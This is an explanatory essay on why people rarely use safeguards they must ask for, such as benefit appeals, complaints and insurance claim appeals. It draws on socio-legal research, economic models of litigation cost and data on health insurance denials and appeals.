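# When Formal Safeguards Exist Only on Paper Because Invoking Them Is Costly

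## Safeguards that someone has to ask for

Laws and institutions provide many ways to correct a decision that has harmed someone, such as appeals, complaints procedures, compensation schemes, the right to defend a lawsuit, and channels for reporting wrongdoing. Most of them work only if someone invokes them. Sociologists of law and scholars of public administration have studied for half a century why people so often don't, and what a right is worth when its holders rarely use it.

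Suppose a council's software mistakes a cleaner for another woman with the same name, records a second wage that she does not earn, and cuts her housing benefit by £38 a month. She has a month to appeal, and two payslips and a note from her employer would be enough to win. But the council's letter does not mention the second wage, she waits forty minutes on the helpline, and fetching the note would cost her a morning's pay. She assumes she made a mistake on last year's form and lets the deadline pass. In the council's files, her case looks the same as a correct decision that nobody had reason to question.

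Her appeal was an *invoked safeguard*, a protection that operates only if the affected person or a witness takes a step to start it. For example, the buyer of a faulty kettle gets a refund only by returning it, and a cardholder recovers a fraudulent payment only by spotting it and telling the bank. An *automatic safeguard* operates without anyone asking for it. A hygiene inspector visits a restaurant kitchen whether or not a diner has fallen ill, and in many hospitals a second nurse checks the dose of a dangerous drug before the first one gives it. Automatic safeguards cost money in every case, including the great majority where nothing is wrong, and this is the usual reason for preferring invoked safeguards, which move the expense to the user. A safeguard's *invocation cost* is the whole burden of using it: money, time, learning, stress, loss of anonymity and the risk of retaliation.

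### From harm to remedy

The cleaner gave up early, which is typical. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) divides the path to a dispute into three steps. *Naming* is telling oneself that an experience was harmful. *Blaming* is holding another person or organization at fault and believing that something might be done about it. *Claiming* is taking the grievance to them and asking for a remedy. A dispute begins only when the other side rejects all or part of the claim, and a delay that the claimant interprets as resistance counts as a rejection.

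Felstiner and colleagues give the example of shipyard workers with asbestosis. For years, men who installed insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after a decade in the trade. They could not claim compensation until they saw the condition as a disease (naming) and then held the employer or the insulation manufacturer responsible for it (blaming). Felstiner and colleagues suspected that naming might be the critical step, and that the amount of disputing in a society depends more on what people first perceive as an injury than on anything they decide later. They also admitted that naming is the hardest step to study, because a researcher who asks people about harm they haven't recognized tends to alert them to it.

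Blaming can fail as well. People who blame themselves for an experience are less likely to see it as an injury, and less likely to voice a grievance if they do. The cleaner knew she had lost £38 a month, but she blamed it on her own form.

Three more stages follow a rejected claim: filing a formal challenge, getting a hearing, and having the result carried out. Kritzer (2011), who built on the naming and blaming scheme, describes a lawsuit as developing through a series of stages with a barrier between each one and the next. Many people who win their cases still do not get past the last barrier. In a survey of consumers who had won in New York City's small claims court in the early 1970s, almost a third could not collect the money. In a later survey of 195 successful plaintiffs in two Manhattan courts, only half of those with a judgment could collect.

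Miller and Sarat (1981), in *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes*, measured how many people drop out at each stage, using a telephone survey of about 5,000 American households in January 1980. They asked about serious problems from the previous three years, in most cases with at least $1,000 at stake. The table shows how many of every 1,000 grievances reached each later stage, for all problems combined and for three kinds that departed from the general pattern.

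| Stage reached | All grievances | Accidents and injuries | Discrimination | Problems after divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grievance | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claim | 718 | 857 | 294 | 879 |
| Dispute | 449 | 201 | 216 | 765 |
| Lawyer used | 103 | 116 | 29 | 588 |
| Court filing | 50 | 38 | 8 | 451 |

Not every lost case is a failure. Of the 718 people who claimed, 269 got an agreement without resistance and had nothing left to dispute, and 68 per cent of all claimants obtained some or all of what they wanted. Miller and Sarat concluded that Americans do seek redress when the stakes are substantial. This counts against any general account of victims as passive, and it suggests that people use safeguards they have to ask for when the sum is large and the process is familiar. Accident claims had both advantages, because insurers settled them routinely and lawyers took them for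 a share of the winnings.

Discrimination is the striking exception. Seven in ten people with such a grievance asked for nothing, and eight in a thousand reached a court. A review of the same five districts had found many agencies that were cheap to approach, so a lack of agencies does not explain this. Miller and Sarat suggested that a person refused a job needs another job more than a ruling, that some victims blame themselves, and that those who complain, even successfully, become known as troublemakers.

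The survey counted only grievances that people could report, so the base of the pyramid leaves out everyone who never got past naming or blaming, including the cleaner. Nobody checked how many of the reported grievances were justified.

The early losses may also limit what reform can do, because governments usually try to widen access to justice at the later stages, by waiving court fees, opening small claims courts or paying for lawyers. Felstiner and colleagues suspected, without offering data, that such measures may increase inequality, because they help people who have already turned an experience into a dispute, and those people are not a random sample of the injured. Free legal representation would plausibly have done nothing for someone who thought the error was hers.

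### One-time users and repeat players

If the cleaner had appealed, she would have been doing it for the first time, against an organisation that does it every week. *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), by the American law professor Marc Galanter, centres on this difference. *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* (1999), by Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer, calls it perhaps the most influential article in their field. Galanter divided parties into "one-shotters", such as divorcing spouses and accident victims, who use the courts only occasionally, and "repeat players", such as insurers, prosecutors and finance companies, who meet the same kind of dispute many times. A one-shotter's claim tends to be either so large that losing would be a disaster or too small to repay the cost of enforcing it.

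Galanter lists nine advantages of repeat play. Some are economies of scale, such as having specialists, low starting costs for each new case, and familiarity with the officials who run the forum. The repeat player also writes the contract or form, and so decides what evidence will exist if a dispute arises.

The less obvious advantages come from having a long series of cases. An insurer can accept a heavy loss in one lawsuit if its strategy pays off over a thousand, whereas the injured person has only one case. A repeat player can also litigate to get a favourable rule as well as money. Galanter cites a study of car manufacturers whose dealers sued them under a statute on good faith. A manufacturer could afford to spend, say, $40,000 on lawyers in a case it could have settled for $10,000, because a favourable ruling would govern later cases. Manufacturers settled the cases where the facts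 favoured the dealer and fought the rest. The dealers, who wanted money rather than a precedent, took the settlements, so the decided cases came out in the manufacturers' favour.

All this matters more because the institutions don't look for wrongs themselves. In Galanter's account, they are passive and "must be mobilized by the claimant". They are also overloaded, because there are more formal rights than anyone has the resources to enforce. The resulting delay favours whoever already holds the money, which in the invented case is the council. So the most common response to a grievance may be what Galanter calls "lumping it", or making no claim, either because people lack information or because the gain seems too small for the trouble.

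Galanter says at the outset that his essay is conjecture, and repeat players are not always rich or strong. A homeless drinker whom the police arrest every month is a repeat player with none of the advantages. Epp, in *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead" and Its Heirs* (1999), pointed out that Galanter's essay contains two separate claims, that parties with resources do better and that repeat play explains why. If money matters most, a grant for a lawyer should close much of the gap, but if repetition does, the weaker side needs a body that brings many similar cases and can choose among them. An ordinary lawyer is a poor substitute because professional ethics forbid sacrificing one client's case to help the next client.

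*A Classic at 25* (1999), a retrospective on the article, goes further and argues that success in court has relatively little to do with how powerful parties prosper. That seems right for invoked safeguards, most of which never reach a judge. Galanter's distinction also applies outside court, wherever a *decision-maker* (the company, agency or platform whose decision a safeguard is meant to check) handles thousands of cases and the person on the other side handles one.

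### Three kinds of burden

The most useful list of the costs a first-time user faces comes from research on welfare benefits. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) sorts the costs of dealing with the state into three kinds. *Learning costs* are the effort of finding out that a programme exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply. *Compliance costs* are the forms, the documents and the demands of officials. *Psychological costs* are stigma, stress and the loss of control over one's own affairs. The cleaner faced all three. She did not know what the software had got wrong, she needed a note from her employer, and she would have had to argue with the office that pays part of her rent.

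The effects can be large. In one survey that Moynihan and colleagues cite, 43 per cent of people eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid American workers, had never heard of it, and 33 per cent wrongly believed they did not qualify. Reminders from the tax authority raised take-up by 41 per cent among people who had not at first claimed, and simpler reminders worked better. Stigma also discourages people from applying. Of people who probably qualified for food stamps but did not receive them, 27 per cent said they would not apply, and many disliked the thought of living on handouts or being seen with the stamps in a shop.

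These figures cover people applying for a benefit, but it seems fair to apply them to people challenging a decision, since the two tasks are much alike. A challenge is probably harder, because the person making it also faces an opponent.

Part of the explanation is psychological. People put off a nuisance today even when that means losing a much larger benefit later, and they overvalue the situation they are already in. A requirement that looks trivial to the official who designed it can therefore drive away a large share of the people it applies to. For the same reasons, the default matters a great deal. Many more employees save in a private plan when they are enrolled automatically and must opt out than when they must opt in. A safeguard that someone has to ask for works like an opt-in plan, because the decision stands if the person does nothing.

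Moynihan and colleagues stress that many burdens serve legitimate purposes. An appeal that required no evidence would be hard to decide. But burdens are also often the result of deliberate policy, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's summary of Herd and Moynihan's later book, which it published, and they fall hardest on people with the least money and composure. A legislature that does not want to abolish a right can make it tiresome to use, and few people outside will notice.

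### Four ways to fail

A safeguard can go unused, or be useless, for four different reasons, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

People may not know that a safeguard exists. Telling them can help, as the tax-credit reminders show, but it is often not enough. In the European Union's 2024 survey of LGBTIQ people, reported by Eunews (2024), 60 per cent of victims of discrimination knew of at least one equality body, an office set up to help in such cases, but only 11 per cent had reported what happened to an official body. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, FRA (2025), found that awareness of equality bodies was improving among Roma and Travellers, while the share who report discrimination had fallen from 16 per cent in 2016 to under 6 per cent. FRA's *Rights of Roma and Travellers in 13 European countries* (2025) found that their trust in the police and the legal system had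 also risen over the period. The earlier and later surveys covered slightly different countries, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but greater awareness plainly did not bring more reports.

A person may lack the money or time to invoke a safeguard. They know of the right and may be confident of winning, but using it would still leave them worse off. Whether a challenge is worth making depends on the chance of success, the sum at stake, and the money and time required.

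People may not ask for a safeguard because they are afraid. Galanter tells of a lawyer at a New York brokerage house who sued the firm, with no ill will on either side, because that was the only way to test a state law on fingerprinting employees. The lawyer lost the job, reported being "virtually blacklisted on Wall Street", and was then refused unemployment pay for having provoked the dismissal. Free legal help would not have prevented any of that. Fear is the typical obstacle when people have to go on living or working among those they complain about.

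People may also use the safeguard and find that nothing changes, like the plaintiffs in Manhattan who won judgments they could not collect. People who have never tried come to expect the same. Almost half of those in the LGBTIQ survey who had not reported discrimination said that nothing would have happened if they had. They may have been wrong, but people who expect a safeguard to fail will not use it, even after someone repairs it.

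In practice the reasons mix. Euronews (2021) describes an earlier study by the same agency, which found that as many as nine in ten hate crimes never reach the police. The article gives three reasons: victims think a report would change nothing, find the process too difficult, or do not trust the police.

Three rates help to tell how an invoked safeguard is doing.

- The *usage rate* is the share of decisions open to challenge that people do in fact challenge.
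- The *reversal rate* is the share of decided challenges that end with the original decision wholly or partly overturned.
- The *error rate* is the share of all decisions that were wrong, whether or not anyone challenged them.

A decision-maker can calculate the usage and reversal rates from its own files, but not the error rate. The reversal rate is a poor estimate of the error rate because the cases people challenge differ from those they don't.

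## When a challenge is worth its cost

A person who suspects that a decision is wrong has to weigh what a challenge might win her against what it will cost. On average, a challenge pays when

*pB* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*L*

Here *p* is the chance of winning, *B* is the benefit of winning, *c* is the invocation cost, which she bears whether she wins or loses, and *L* is the extra loss if the challenge fails, such as the other side's legal fees. The formula elaborates a rule for lawsuits from Shavell's (2003) *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, that a plaintiff sues when the cost of suing is less than the expected benefit. Both versions assume that the person deciding cares only about the average result. People who dislike risk need a larger margin, and someone with a single case has more reason to dislike risk than a repeat player with a thousand.

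Suppose a hospital wrongly bills one patient $300 and another $30,000. Disputing either bill costs $400 in unpaid leave and copies of records, and has an 80 per cent chance of getting the bill cancelled. A patient who loses also owes a $500 collection fee. The table adds a third patient, with a wrong bill for $1,500. Its last column gives the lowest chance of winning at which a dispute is worth its cost, (*c* + *L*)/(*B* + *L*), where *B* is the bill, *c* is the cost of disputing it and *L* is the collection fee.

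| Wrong bill | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Lowest chance worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $240 | $500 | None |
| $1,500 | $1,200 | $500 | 45% |
| $30,000 | $24,000 | $500 | 3% |

The patient with the $300 bill would lose money even if she were certain to win, because she would spend $400 to save $300. When *B* is smaller than *c*, no chance of success is high enough to justify a challenge. The patient with the $30,000 bill should dispute it even if she will probably lose. Hiring a lawyer raises the threshold considerably. Shavell supposes 20 hours of a lawyer's time at $250 an hour, which comes to $5,000 before counting the client's own time. People with smaller losses will therefore let them go even when they are certain to win.

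Doubt about the chance of winning matters most in the middle of the table. The patient with the $1,500 bill would be $700 better off, on average, if she disputed it, but she decides based on what she thinks her chance is. If she thinks it is 40 per cent, she expects to gain $600 at a cost of $700, so she pays the bill. She could ask an adviser first. Suppose she thinks her case is equally likely to be hopeless or to have an 80 per cent chance. Advice that settled which was true would be worth $350 to her (half of $700), so it would make sense to pay $250 for it but not $400. When the loss is small, finding out whether one has a case can cost more than the answer is worth.

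Someone who does not know that a decision is wrong, or that she may challenge it, never considers whether a challenge would be worthwhile. If four in ten patients with a wrong $30,000 bill notice the mistake, at most four in ten will dispute it, however easy the hospital makes the procedure. The cleaner was losing £456 a year, far more than an appeal would have cost her, but she never compared the two because she blamed herself.

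### What errors cost the decision-maker

The decision-maker has a calculation of its own. Its expected cost for each wrong decision is

*u* × *r* × *K*

where *u* is the usage rate among wrong decisions, *r* is the reversal rate among the wrong decisions that people challenge, and *K* is what a reversal costs the decision-maker. Since the three multiply, a very low usage rate makes the product small almost regardless of the other two.

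A hypothetical credit-reference agency produces 100,000 reports a year, and its software wrongly marks 5 per cent of the people in them as bad payers. Each mistake costs the person $300 in extra interest and earns the agency nothing. The agency upholds three-quarters of justified complaints, and each correction costs it $400 in staff time and compensation. For $2 a report, it could add a second check that would cut the error rate to 1 per cent. The table shows the agency's yearly cost with and without the check.

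| Share of victims who complain | Cost without the check | Cost with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $30,000 | $206,000 |
| 10% | $150,000 | $230,000 |
| 20% | $300,000 | $260,000 |

When 2 per cent of victims complain, a mistake that costs the victim $300 costs the agency $6 on average. The check would save the public $1.2 million a year at a cost of $200,000, but it would save the agency only $24,000 in reversals, so an agency that considers only its own costs won't adopt it. The check would pay for itself for the agency only if about one victim in six complained. A fairer complaints procedure would make little difference by itself, because upholding every justified complaint instead of three-quarters of them would raise the agency's cost per mistake only from $6 to $8.

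The table also shows a less creditable way to save money. An agency that faces complaints from 20 per cent of its victims can spend $260,000 a year with the check in place, or it can leave the software alone, make the complaint form tedious enough to halve complaints, and spend $150,000. This agency does not profit from its mistakes, and an organization that does has even less reason to prevent them. A hospital that overcharges patients by $300 keeps the extra money from everyone who pays without protest, so greater care would reduce its revenue as well as take up staff time.

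Without the check, the victims together lose $1.5 million a year. One person who lost that much would hire a lawyer, but the average loss among 5,000 victims is $300, which may well be less than the cost of complaining. Shavell gives the example of a factory whose smoke makes the paint peel on nearby houses. Inexpensive smoke scrubbers would prevent the damage, but no householder has lost enough to sue, and the factory's owners know this.

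Some decision-makers will be careful even if nobody challenges them. Shavell points out that firms have a reason not to injure their customers even if nobody sues, because customers who learn of the danger go elsewhere or pay less. That pressure is weak where the person harmed is not the customer or cannot go elsewhere. A credit-reference agency sells its reports to lenders, not to the people they describe, and a benefit claimant cannot take her claim to a rival council.

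Publicity can also make *K* much larger than the cost of one reversal. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 disputes in which people made demands on those responsible for an AI system. In one, British students forced the withdrawal of an algorithm for awarding A-level grades, which decide university places. The outcomes of the disputes depended partly on the institution's own costs and benefits, including whether it had a workable alternative to the system. Pi and colleagues chose well-documented and mostly high-impact cases, so their sample can't show how often an ordinary complaint becomes public. It does show that institutions also influence the other terms of the formula, since their common responses included restricting people's ability to contest a decision, avoiding scrutiny, and delaying.

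Withholding information may be the easiest of these. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), a paper on what people need to know to contest an algorithm's decision, notes that an institution may prefer that they not find the error, since discovery can bring liability or a loss of trust. The institution writing the explanation therefore often has a reason to leave out what would help a challenger most.

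### What a challenge does for other people

A person deciding whether to challenge a decision counts only her own gain. If the cleaner had appealed, the council might have discovered that its software was mixing up people who shared a name, and corrected other claimants' benefits too. Her *B* doesn't include that money because none of it would have gone to her.

Precedents have the same effect on a larger scale. Shavell imagines pollution that may cause cancer, where the link is hard to prove. The first plaintiff has to pay for the proof and might reasonably decide not to, even though everyone who sued later could rely on the result.

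Deterrence is the easiest benefit to overlook because it consists of harm that never happens. Shavell illustrates it with an accident that costs its victim $1,000. The injurer could reduce the chance of the accident from 10 per cent to 1 per cent by spending $10. A lawsuit would cost the victim $3,000 and the injurer $2,000. No victim will spend $3,000 to recover $1,000, so nobody sues, the injurer takes no care, and the expected loss is $100. If victims always sued, the injurer would spend the $10. The total expected cost would be $10 plus a 1 per cent chance of losing $6,000 in damage and legal fees, or $70. Society would be better off with the lawsuits, even though each one would cost five times the sum in dispute.

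The general condition has three parts. Let *q* be the chance of harm when nobody sues, *q′* the lower chance when victims do sue, *h* the harm, *x* the cost of the precaution, and *C* the legal costs of everyone involved, including the state. Lawsuits are worth having when

*q′C* < (*q* − *q′*)*h* − *x*

that is, when the expected legal costs are less than the value of the harm prevented, net of what prevention costs. In the example, $50 is less than $80. The victim asks a different question, whether *h* exceeds her own legal costs, and nothing guarantees that the two answers will agree.

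A lawsuit can also be worth bringing for the victim but not for society. If an accident costs the victim $10,000 and no precaution could have prevented it, she will still spend $3,000 on a lawsuit to recover her loss. The suit moves money from one person to another and uses up $5,000 of the two sides' money in legal costs, without making future accidents rarer. Shavell suspects that many lawsuits over car accidents are like this, since drivers already have strong reasons not to crash. So economic theory implies that people make too little use of their rights where losses are small, widely spread and cheap to prevent, as with the credit reports and the peeling paint, but not in every case.

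Even when victims do sue, injurers may pay too little for their carelessness. Shavell argues that an injurer should pay $14,000 if he causes $10,000 of harm and the resulting suit costs the victim $3,000 and the courts $1,000. Most complaints procedures only give the complainant what she should have had in the first place.

Shavell finds no simple policy that would produce the right number of lawsuits, because the right number depends on how much lawsuits deter harm, which is hard to measure. Subsidies might help with a broad class of small harms. *Fee-shifting*, a rule that makes the losing side pay some or all of the winner's legal costs, can make a small but strong claim worth bringing. But it also raises *L*, which discourages people who have a good case but are unsure of it.

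### Cost as a filter

If challenges were free, people would challenge correct decisions as well as wrong ones. Shavell makes the best case for charging something. Litigants often know whether the court got their case wrong, and when they do, the right price for an appeal will attract the victims of error and deter everyone else. Suppose a successful appeal is worth $100,000, and appeal judges reverse 80 per cent of the wrong decisions they hear and 30 per cent of the correct ones. An appeal is then worth $80,000 to the victim of an error and $30,000 to someone who deserved to lose, so at a cost of $50,000 only the victim appeals. The state can bring the cost to $50,000 by adding a $40,000 fee if appeals would otherwise cost $10,000, or by offering a $50,000 subsidy if they would otherwise cost $100,000.

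This scheme is attractive because the state pays to review only the cases that need it. Shavell also concludes that a legal system with an appeals process should spend less on getting the first decision right. That follows only if most victims of error appeal. If a government cut spending on first decisions for this reason and only 2 per cent of the victims appealed, it would make matters worse.

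Shavell recognises that litigants may not be able to tell whether a decision was wrong. The example is also limited because everyone in it has the same $100,000 at stake. When stakes vary as much as they do in the hospital example, a fixed cost selects large claims rather than good ones. There, a cost of $400 deters a patient with a wrong $300 bill and an 80 per cent chance of winning. It does not deter a patient who correctly owes $30,000 and has a 5 per cent chance of persuading the hospital otherwise, because her expected benefit of $1,500 exceeds her expected cost of $875.

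Economists have studied the same idea in welfare programmes. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, use the word *ordeal* for a requirement that burdens the applicant and benefits nobody, such as a tedious procedure. If a payment is worth 100 units of well-being to one applicant and 10 to another, an ordeal that takes away 11 units will deter only the second. The government cannot see who needs the money most, but it can infer this from who is willing to go through the ordeal. Nichols and Zeckhauser say that such restrictions must burden impostors substantially more than the intended recipients. They thought that work requirements might qualify, because someone with few alternatives gives up little by taking a badly paid job, while someone with hidden earnings gives up a lot.

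Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, tested the idea on American disability benefits. The Social Security Administration closed 118 local offices from 2000 onwards. Staff in these offices help people apply, but examiners elsewhere decide whether an applicant is disabled, so a closure made applying harder without changing the medical standard. Because the agency did not choose the offices at random, they compared areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later. Nothing they could observe consistently predicted which offices would close sooner, and applications in the two groups had followed the same trend beforehand.

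Applications fell by 10 per cent and awards by 16 per cent. If the extra trouble had mainly put off people with weak claims, awards would have fallen by a smaller percentage than applications. In a typical postal area, 3.3 fewer people applied each quarter and 2.6 fewer received benefits, so most of the people put off would apparently have qualified. In the comparison areas, only a little over half of all applicants qualified.

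Deshpande and Li also sorted applicants by how examiners had treated their claims.

| Result of the claim | Fall in applications |
|---|---|
| Never approved | 5% |
| Refused at first, approved on appeal | 34% |
| Approved at first, recovery possible | 17% |
| Approved at first, recovery not expected | 3% |

The people with the most severe conditions kept applying. So did most of those with no valid claim, many of whom had earned little or nothing in the previous two years and perhaps had few other options. Applications fell most, by far, among people who would have needed an appeal to get what they were entitled to. They faced two rounds of paperwork, which may be why one more obstacle deterred so many.

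Applications also fell by 14 per cent among people who had not finished high school and by 5 per cent among college graduates. They fell by 11 per cent among people who had earned less than $5,000 a year and by 4 per cent among those who had earned more than $25,000.

Office staff may have helped applicants describe their conditions, which weakens this evidence. Some people who applied without that help may have been rejected for lack of it, which would also reduce awards by more than applications. Deshpande and Li could not rule this out. It would change the explanation but hardly justify the filter, since people with valid claims would still lose benefits because of an obstacle unrelated to their health.

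Applications fell surprisingly far given how modest the obstacles were. At the nearest office still open, the average wait rose by about five minutes, and the average application took three or four days longer to process. Extra driving distance explained only 4 per cent of the fall in applications, while crowding at the remaining offices explained 54 per cent. Assuming a closure added 15 hours to the work of applying, people behaved as if their time were worth about $100 an hour, far more than most of them could have earned. Deshpande and Li suggest that people may have given too much weight to immediate trouble, heard less about the programme once the office was gone, or come to expect more difficulty later because of the closure. In the formula, *c* can therefore be several times what an outsider would estimate from the time required.

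The closures cost society 5.4 times what they saved, a net loss of $1.2 billion, by the agency's own standard of disability. Under a stricter standard, where only applicants with no prospect of recovery deserve benefits, the closures did more good than harm because they saved money on everyone else. This kind of argument applies less to appeals against errors. Someone may think disability rules are too generous, but it is hard to argue that a patient should pay a bill she does not owe.

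Ordeals have worked elsewhere. Deshpande and Li describe an experiment by Alatas and colleagues in Indonesia, where requiring people to apply for welfare in person instead of enrolling them automatically mostly screened out higher-income households. In an American experiment by Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, helping people apply for food stamps brought in recipients who were healthier than existing ones and qualified for smaller payments, which suggests the trouble of applying had been keeping out the less needy.

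The kind of burden probably accounts for much of the difference. A morning in a queue costs a well-paid person more than a poorly paid one, so it can favour the poor. A complicated form takes the most effort from people with little education or poor health. In an appendix, Deshpande and Li show that Nichols and Zeckhauser's own model gives the opposite result once the burden falls more heavily on the less able. Most challenges to a decision are like the complicated form, because they require the user to understand a letter, find the relevant rule, gather evidence and make an argument. Fees have a similar effect. A $400 fee is an annoyance to someone with savings, while someone without them may be unable to pay it even for a claim she is certain to win. Whether people challenge a decision therefore depends on their resources as well as on whether they are right.

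Property tax appeals show this among people challenging a decision rather than applying for a benefit. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, values homes with a machine-learning model. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) analysed 3.7 million assessments from 2021 to 2024. Owners appealed to the assessor in 13 per cent of cases, and half of those appeals lowered the valuation. An owner whose home was valued at 2.7 times another's was 6.5 percentage points more likely to appeal. The formula predicts this, because the saving grows with the home's value while the effort of appealing stays the same.

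Owners of expensive homes won their appeals more often, which a simple comparison of costs and benefits does not predict. An appeal can be worth its cost to them even when the case is weak, so they should lose more often. They may have had better evidence or better advice, but Liu's figures do not show whether they did. Owners in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents appealed less and were less likely to hire a professional, yet those who did appeal won larger reductions. Liu interprets this to mean that they appealed when the overvaluation was obvious. If so, many smaller errors in those neighbourhoods probably went unchallenged, though Liu could not observe errors among owners who never appealed.

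For years the county had overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones, so the owners with the most to complain about were not the ones most likely to appeal. In Chicago in 2020, appeals left this bias almost unchanged. The new model, introduced in the city the following year, removed about half of the bias, whether or not owners appealed. That estimate is imprecise because Liu had only three regions to compare. The same model brought no such improvement in the suburbs.

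## Health insurance denials and what appeal figures reveal

American health insurers refuse tens of millions of claims and requests for treatment every year, and federal rules require many of them to report publicly how often patients appeal and how the appeals end. Patients and regulators would most like to know how often denials are wrong, but the share of appeals that succeed doesn't reliably measure that.

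### From refusal to outside review

An insurer can refuse coverage before or after treatment. For expensive care, many plans require *prior authorization*, meaning the doctor must get the insurer's approval before treating the patient. In other cases, the doctor or hospital treats the patient and then sends the insurer a claim. Either way, an insurer that refuses sends a notice giving a reason.

The next step is an *internal appeal*, in which the insurer reconsiders its decision. The patient, or a doctor acting for the patient, argues that the plan covers the care and usually sends more medical records. If the insurer upholds its refusal, the patient may be able to request an *external appeal*, also called external review, in which an independent reviewer decides, but only certain types of claim qualify. A patient who was refused prior authorization has to wait for the care, pay for it or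 go without during the appeal, while one who has already had the treatment is disputing a bill.

### Marketplace claims

The health research organization KFF analysed plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal website for people who buy their own insurance, in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). Insurers denied about 85 million in-network claims, or 19 per cent of those they received. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, about three in every thousand. Insurers upheld 165,863 of the appealed denials. That is 63 per cent, but KFF gives the share as 66 per cent, and the difference may arise because the government withholds any count below ten.

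Patients then took at least 5,881 cases to external review, about 4 per cent of the denials that insurers had upheld. Out of every 100,000 denials, about 309 led to an internal appeal, a little over 100 of those appeals succeeded, and seven cases went to an outside reviewer. KFF could not calculate how often the outside reviewers sided with the patient because some counts were withheld.

Many people don't know that external review exists. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 34 per cent of marketplace enrollees knew they could appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, compared with 58 per cent of people on Medicare, the federal programme for older Americans. Lack of awareness is unlikely to fully explain why so few people use external review, though. People who had lost an internal appeal were probably better informed than the average enrollee, yet hardly any of them sought external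 review. Some of them had claims that did not qualify.

An insurer can reply that a low appeal rate is no concern, because most denials are administrative and the doctor's office fixes them by resubmitting the claim. A claim that misspells the patient's name, for example, needs a correction rather than an appeal. If a hospital files too late, it may have to absorb the loss, leaving the patient with nothing to contest.

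KFF's figures partly support this reply. Administrative problems, such as duplicate claims or missing information, made up 25 per cent of the reasons insurers gave for in-network denials. Excluded services made up 13 per cent, lack of prior authorization or a referral 9 per cent, and lack of medical necessity only 5 per cent. The largest category, at 36 per cent, was "other". Administrative reasons would be a majority only if they also made up more than two-thirds of the "other" category, which nobody outside the insurers can check.

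Resubmission explains less than it seems to, because the 85 million figure excludes claims that an insurer first denied and then paid when the doctor resubmitted them. The figure still includes some cases where the doctor's office filed a new claim instead of resubmitting the old one.

If only denials for lack of medical necessity were worth appealing, and every appeal in 2024 was against one of them, patients would have appealed about 6 per cent of these denials. This assumes they made up 5 per cent of the 85 million denials, or about 4.3 million. The estimate is rough because insurers report reasons rather than claims, and one claim can have several reasons. But even on assumptions this favourable to the insurers, patients left unappealed more than nine in ten of the denials in which an insurer had overruled their doctor's judgement.

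### Prior authorization in Medicare Advantage

The administrative reply is weaker for prior authorization, where the insurer refuses care that a doctor has ordered and the patient has not yet received. The fullest figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that now cover more than half of people on Medicare. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, 7.7 per cent of the total. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, up from 7.5 per cent in 2019, and insurers wholly or partly overturned 80.7 per cent of those they reconsidered.

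Skilled nursing facilities provide short-term nursing and therapy to people leaving hospital. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), examined the decisions 19 insurers made in June 2024 on requests for admission to these facilities. The insurers refused 12 per cent of requests. Patients and doctors appealed 18 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers overturned 95 per cent of those appealed. Insurers refused 40 per cent of requests for people who already lived in a nursing home, compared with 11 per cent for everyone else.

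Eighty-two per cent of refusals went unchallenged, even though these patients seemed to have strong reason to appeal. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) puts the average price traditional Medicare pays for a stay in a skilled nursing facility at $16,000. With a 95 per cent chance of winning, an appeal would be worth about $15,000, far more than the paperwork could cost, even before AI drafting tools made it cheaper.

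Patients may not have appealed because they didn't know how good their chances were. They were ill, and may have preferred to go home rather than argue from a hospital bed. Or those who did not appeal may have had weaker cases, and so a much lower chance of winning than 95 per cent. The published rates are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Bounds on the error rate

On average, patients appealed 115 of every 1,000 denials by Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024. The insurers overturned 93 of those and upheld 22. If we assume for now that every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld one was right, the figures show whether those 115 denials were correct, but contain no information about the 885 that nobody appealed.

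If all 885 were correct, the only wrong denials were the 93 that insurers overturned, and the error rate was 9 per cent. If all 885 were wrong, there were 978 wrong denials, and the error rate was 98 per cent. In general, where *u* is the usage rate, *r* the reversal rate and *e* the share of denials that were wrong,

*ur* ≤ *e* ≤ *ur* + (1 − *u*)

The lower bound counts the errors that appeals exposed. The upper bound adds every denial that nobody appealed. The gap between them is 1 − *u*, the share of denials that nobody appealed, so it depends only on the appeal rate. A higher reversal rate raises both bounds by the same amount.

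The table shows the formula's results for the marketplace claims, all Medicare Advantage prior authorization, and three kinds of care after a hospital stay. The figures for rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals come from KFF's summary of a second report by the inspector general.

| Type of denial | Appealed | Overturned on appeal | Possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace claims | 0.3% | 34–37% | 0.1% to 99.8% |
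| Medicare Advantage, all services | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Rehabilitation facilities | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
| Long-term care hospitals | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |

The ranges are so wide that they are of little use as estimates, but the lower bound for skilled nursing care means that at least one in six refusals was wrong, if the insurers were right to reverse themselves.

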